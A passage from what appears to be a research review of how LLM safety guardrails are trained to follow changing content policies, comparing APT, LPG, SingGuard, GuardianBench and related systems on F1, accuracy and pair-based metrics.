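With edited policies alone, the model caught every violation, but half of its blocks were wrong. In that training data, altered policies appeared only with unsafe prompts. A model could therefore learn to block whenever the policy looked unfamiliar, as the financial policy always does. Deleting categories adds 4,138 safe prompts with altered policies, so an altered policy no longer always comes with an unsafe prompt. This seems a likely reason why the two changes work well only together.

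The full method raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.83 for the Llama model. The version with duplicated examples shows that the number of examples wasn't the cause, but it doesn't control for the balance of labels. About 51% of the original examples are unsafe, and turning safe prompts into unsafe ones raises this to 67% in the full APT dataset. That alone could make a model block more. The untrained model's precision and recall imply that at most about 39% of the 2,333 test prompts are unsafe. At that share, APT caught roughly 200 more violations than ordinary fine-tuning and wrongly blocked about 75 more safe prompts. That tradeoff suits most purposes, but it could come from a lower threshold for blocking rather than from applying the policy more accurately.

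Results for Gemma 2 2B are weaker. Its F1 on the financial policy was 0.81 before training, 0.75 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.80 with APT, so APT only made up for the drop caused by ordinary fine-tuning. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of unsafe prompts from both familiar and new categories, the model caught 74% before training, 64% with ordinary fine-tuning and 57% with APT.

The scores for naming the violated category are clearer evidence that APT makes a model use its policy. On the financial policy, category F1 was 0.19 for both untrained models, fell to 0.02 or less with ordinary fine-tuning, and rose to 0.39 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma with APT. More frequent blocking can't explain the rise, because the model has to pick the right category from a list it wasn't trained on. The financial policy was not completely new to the developers, though, because they used 800 other examples from the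 same dataset for validation.

**Deleting the broken rule.** Li, Zhao and Xiao trained their guardrail, LPG, on flips in the other direction. In 30% of the unsafe training examples, they removed the rule that the content broke and changed the label to safe. They make the same change in their own test of responsiveness.

LPG is the best counterexample to the claim that opposite labels suffice. Sadhu and colleagues found that it rarely changes its verdict when a permissive rule replaces the rule that was violated. Its training may explain this. If the training policies differ only in whether they include a rule about the subject, a guardrail can get the right answer by checking whether the policy mentions the subject. This shortcut fails on a permissive replacement, which mentions the subject but reverses the answer. A pair loss on the same examples would reward the same shortcut, since the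 two halves of each pair differ only in whether the rule is present. The remedy would be to train on permissive rules as well as missing ones.

### Going through the rules one by one

In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail for text and images on a wider range of policy changes and added written reasoning. The guardrail is from the Chinese company Ant Group. Its training set has about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 with images, and more than a million of these examples include reasoning.

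For part of the training data, the researchers edited rules and relabelled the same content under the new versions. Edits could widen a rule, narrow it, add an exemption or change what counts as evidence, so some safe content became unsafe and vice versa. Other models then checked that each label followed from the edited rule. The researchers also showed the model full policies, partial policies, single rules and reworded rules.

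Training had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, with separate weights for the verdict, the reasoning and the category. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several complete answers to the same input. Each answer's reward is

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{category}}$$

and training makes answers with an above-average reward more likely. It compares different answers to one case, not the scores of two cases, so neither stage contains a pair loss.

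SingGuard always gives a quick verdict first. It can stop there, or it can go through the rules one by one, note whether each applies and give a final verdict that may overrule the first. Bai and colleagues were concerned that the model would learn to produce reasoning that only justified its first verdict, so they excluded that verdict from the reinforcement learning update. In a hybrid mode, SingGuard goes through the rules only when the probability of its first verdict is below a set level.

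The test has 2,000 cases, split evenly into four groups by whether the content is harmful by ordinary standards and whether the active policy forbids it. A guardrail that ignored the policy and used ordinary standards would therefore score 50%. The table gives percentage accuracy for the base model and for the trained 8B guardrail with and without reasoning.

| Content | Policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, quick | SingGuard, reasoning |
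|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | forbids it | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Harmful | allows it | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Harmless | forbids it | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| Harmless | allows it | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Average | | 64.65 | 71.95 | 74.15 |

The whole improvement comes from enforcing bans, and SingGuard became slightly worse at allowing content that the policy permits. However, it also became better at separating the cases, rather than just blocking more overall. Combining the four groups gives a $d'$ of about 0.9 for the base model and 1.3 for SingGuard with reasoning. By the same estimate, PolicyShiftGuard's second stage did not improve this separation.

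Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 70.9% and accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. This is good evidence that opposite labels and an ordinary loss can improve policy-following, though the training also included a lot of other safety data. Performance is still low, with SingGuard missing 43% of the harmless-looking content that a policy forbids. If its errors on the two sides of a flip were independent, it would get both sides right a little over half the time, compared with 37% for the base model. The test cases also come from the same kind of pipeline as the training data, so results on human-written policies may be lower.

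### Why reasoning helped SingGuard

Reasoning made SingGuard slightly more accurate but made PolicyShiftGuard much less accurate. It improved SingGuard's accuracy by only 2.2 points, or 44 of the 2,000 cases, and increased the time per decision from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds. Hybrid mode kept most of the benefit, with 73.8% accuracy at 0.67 seconds per decision.

One likely reason for the contrast is the training data. SingGuard's explanations work through the active rules, and the developers discarded any explanation whose conclusion didn't match the label. Going through the rules in order is useful when a policy has several clauses, whereas PolicyShiftGuard's short justifications of a known answer don't show how to find it.

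The comparisons also differ. SingGuard's quick and reasoning modes use the same trained model, so comparing them shows what reasoning adds when the model makes a decision. PolicyShiftGuard's two versions were trained differently from the start, and the short-answer version was unusually strong because all of its training went into the verdict. These explanations are compatible, and neither set of experiments can separate them.

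The results for SafeGuard-VL, the image guardrail from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, are a reason not to credit reinforcement learning by itself. Bai and colleagues cite the guardrail as evidence that training grounded in the policy transfers better than training on a fixed policy. But Song and colleagues tested it on SafeEditBench, the benchmark Piao and colleagues built alongside SafeGuard-VL, and found that its reinforcement-learning version did slightly worse than untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Guardrails can be sensitive to prompt format, so SafeGuard-VL may do better in its original setup.

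### Paired scenes and a loss on single verdicts

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast with BP-Adapt, because its data is in pairs but its training signal is not. It studies whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Each of its 1,512 pairs shows one scene with two instructions. For example, in a living room with a curtained window, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could start a fire. These are content pairs, because the instruction changes while the image and the safety standard stay the same.

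A pair counts as correct only if both verdicts are right. The 13 models in the main comparison averaged 24.1%, about the same as tossing a coin for each verdict. They approved 88% of the safe instructions but caught only 30% of the unsafe ones, and most of their failures came from giving both instructions the same verdict. GPT-5.2 got 15.7% of pairs right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 28.7%, though newer models may well do better.

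A version of Qwen3-VL-235B that reasons at length got 38.6% of pairs right, compared with 29.2% for the standard version. It caught more hazards (48% instead of 33%) but also rejected more safe instructions, and its $d'$ was almost the same. Like PSS, pair accuracy can rise when a model that approves too much becomes more cautious, even if the model is no better at telling hazardous cases from safe ones.

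To improve on this, Lu and colleagues added a loss called Verdict Log-Odds Supervision to a standard form of reinforcement learning. It acts on the log-odds of "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where the model gives its verdict. These log-odds are the same as BP-Adapt's raw block score, apart from the sign. But they describe the loss as a signal for each sample, so it is closer to BP-Adapt's label term than to its pair loss. They report that two open models with opposite initial biases got more pairs right with the added loss than with reinforcement learning alone.

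This result fits the earlier algebra, in which pushing each verdict to the correct side of the threshold also separates the pair. It suggests that training the verdict directly may matter more than comparing two verdicts. PolicyShiftGuard's ablations don't show whether this is true, because the run without the pair loss may also have lacked the label term.

### Leaving the model as it is

Some general-purpose models can handle a new policy without further fine-tuning. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the larger general-purpose models scored 80% or more on the financial policy with only the safety training their developers had given them. For an operator with few decisions to make, a capable general-purpose model and a carefully written policy may be enough.

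In that case, most of the work goes into the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues' labelling method can help even without training. An operator can write the policy in two ways, run the same model with each version and look at the cases where the verdicts differ. Each disagreement points to a phrase that needs a definition or an exemption. This won't fix a model that ignores its policy, because it would give the same verdict under both versions.

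The main obstacle is cost. Platforms that screen every upload will still want small, fast guardrails, and these benefit most from training on opposite labels.

### What can be compared

The F1 scores in these studies can't be ranked against each other, partly because the tests contain different shares of violations. A guardrail that blocks everything has an F1 of about 67% on PolicyShiftBench and 78% on Shieldstral's validation set, but at most 56% on the financial policy. An F1 of 83% is therefore a much stronger result on the financial policy than on Shieldstral's validation set.

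"Unseen" policies also differ in how far they are from the training data. CoPE's held-out policies are related to its training policies. Shieldstral's test has new categories, but they cover many of the same harms. APT's financial policy comes from a different field. SingGuard's new rules come from the same kind of pipeline as its training rules. The base models also range from 1 to 9 billion parameters, and some of them could follow policies fairly well before any policy training.

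Comparisons within a study are more informative because the base model and the test stay the same, but each comparison still changes more than the labels.

| System | Comparison | Change | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | without and with generated texts | F1 61 → 84 | 4.4 million more examples, far more "yes" answers |
| APT, Llama 1B | ordinary fine-tuning and APT | F1 71 → 83 | a larger share of unsafe examples |
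| APT, Gemma 2B | ordinary fine-tuning and APT | F1 75 → 80 | the same |
| SingGuard | before and after supervised fine-tuning | accuracy 65 → 71 | millions of other safety examples |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | before and after stage 1 | PSS 5 → 70 | a new output format, familiarity with half of the policies |

CoPE is missing from the table because it has no such comparison. Shieldstral's public data already included texts with opposite answers to different questions, so its first row measures the value of finer distinctions, not of opposite labels themselves.

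All five changes are improvements, and none of them needed a pair loss. They are strong evidence that a guardrail can learn to follow changing policies without a loss that compares its scores. They are much weaker evidence on whether a pair loss would add anything, because testing that requires training the same model on the same pairs with and without it. Among these systems, only PolicyShiftGuard includes this comparison, and forgetting may have distorted its result. APT's data would be good for a second test, since it is small, already contains 7,752 policy pairs, and there is a clear failure to correct. Adding a pair loss when training on this data would show whether comparing scores helps when every pair flips the same way, or only strengthens the shortcut.
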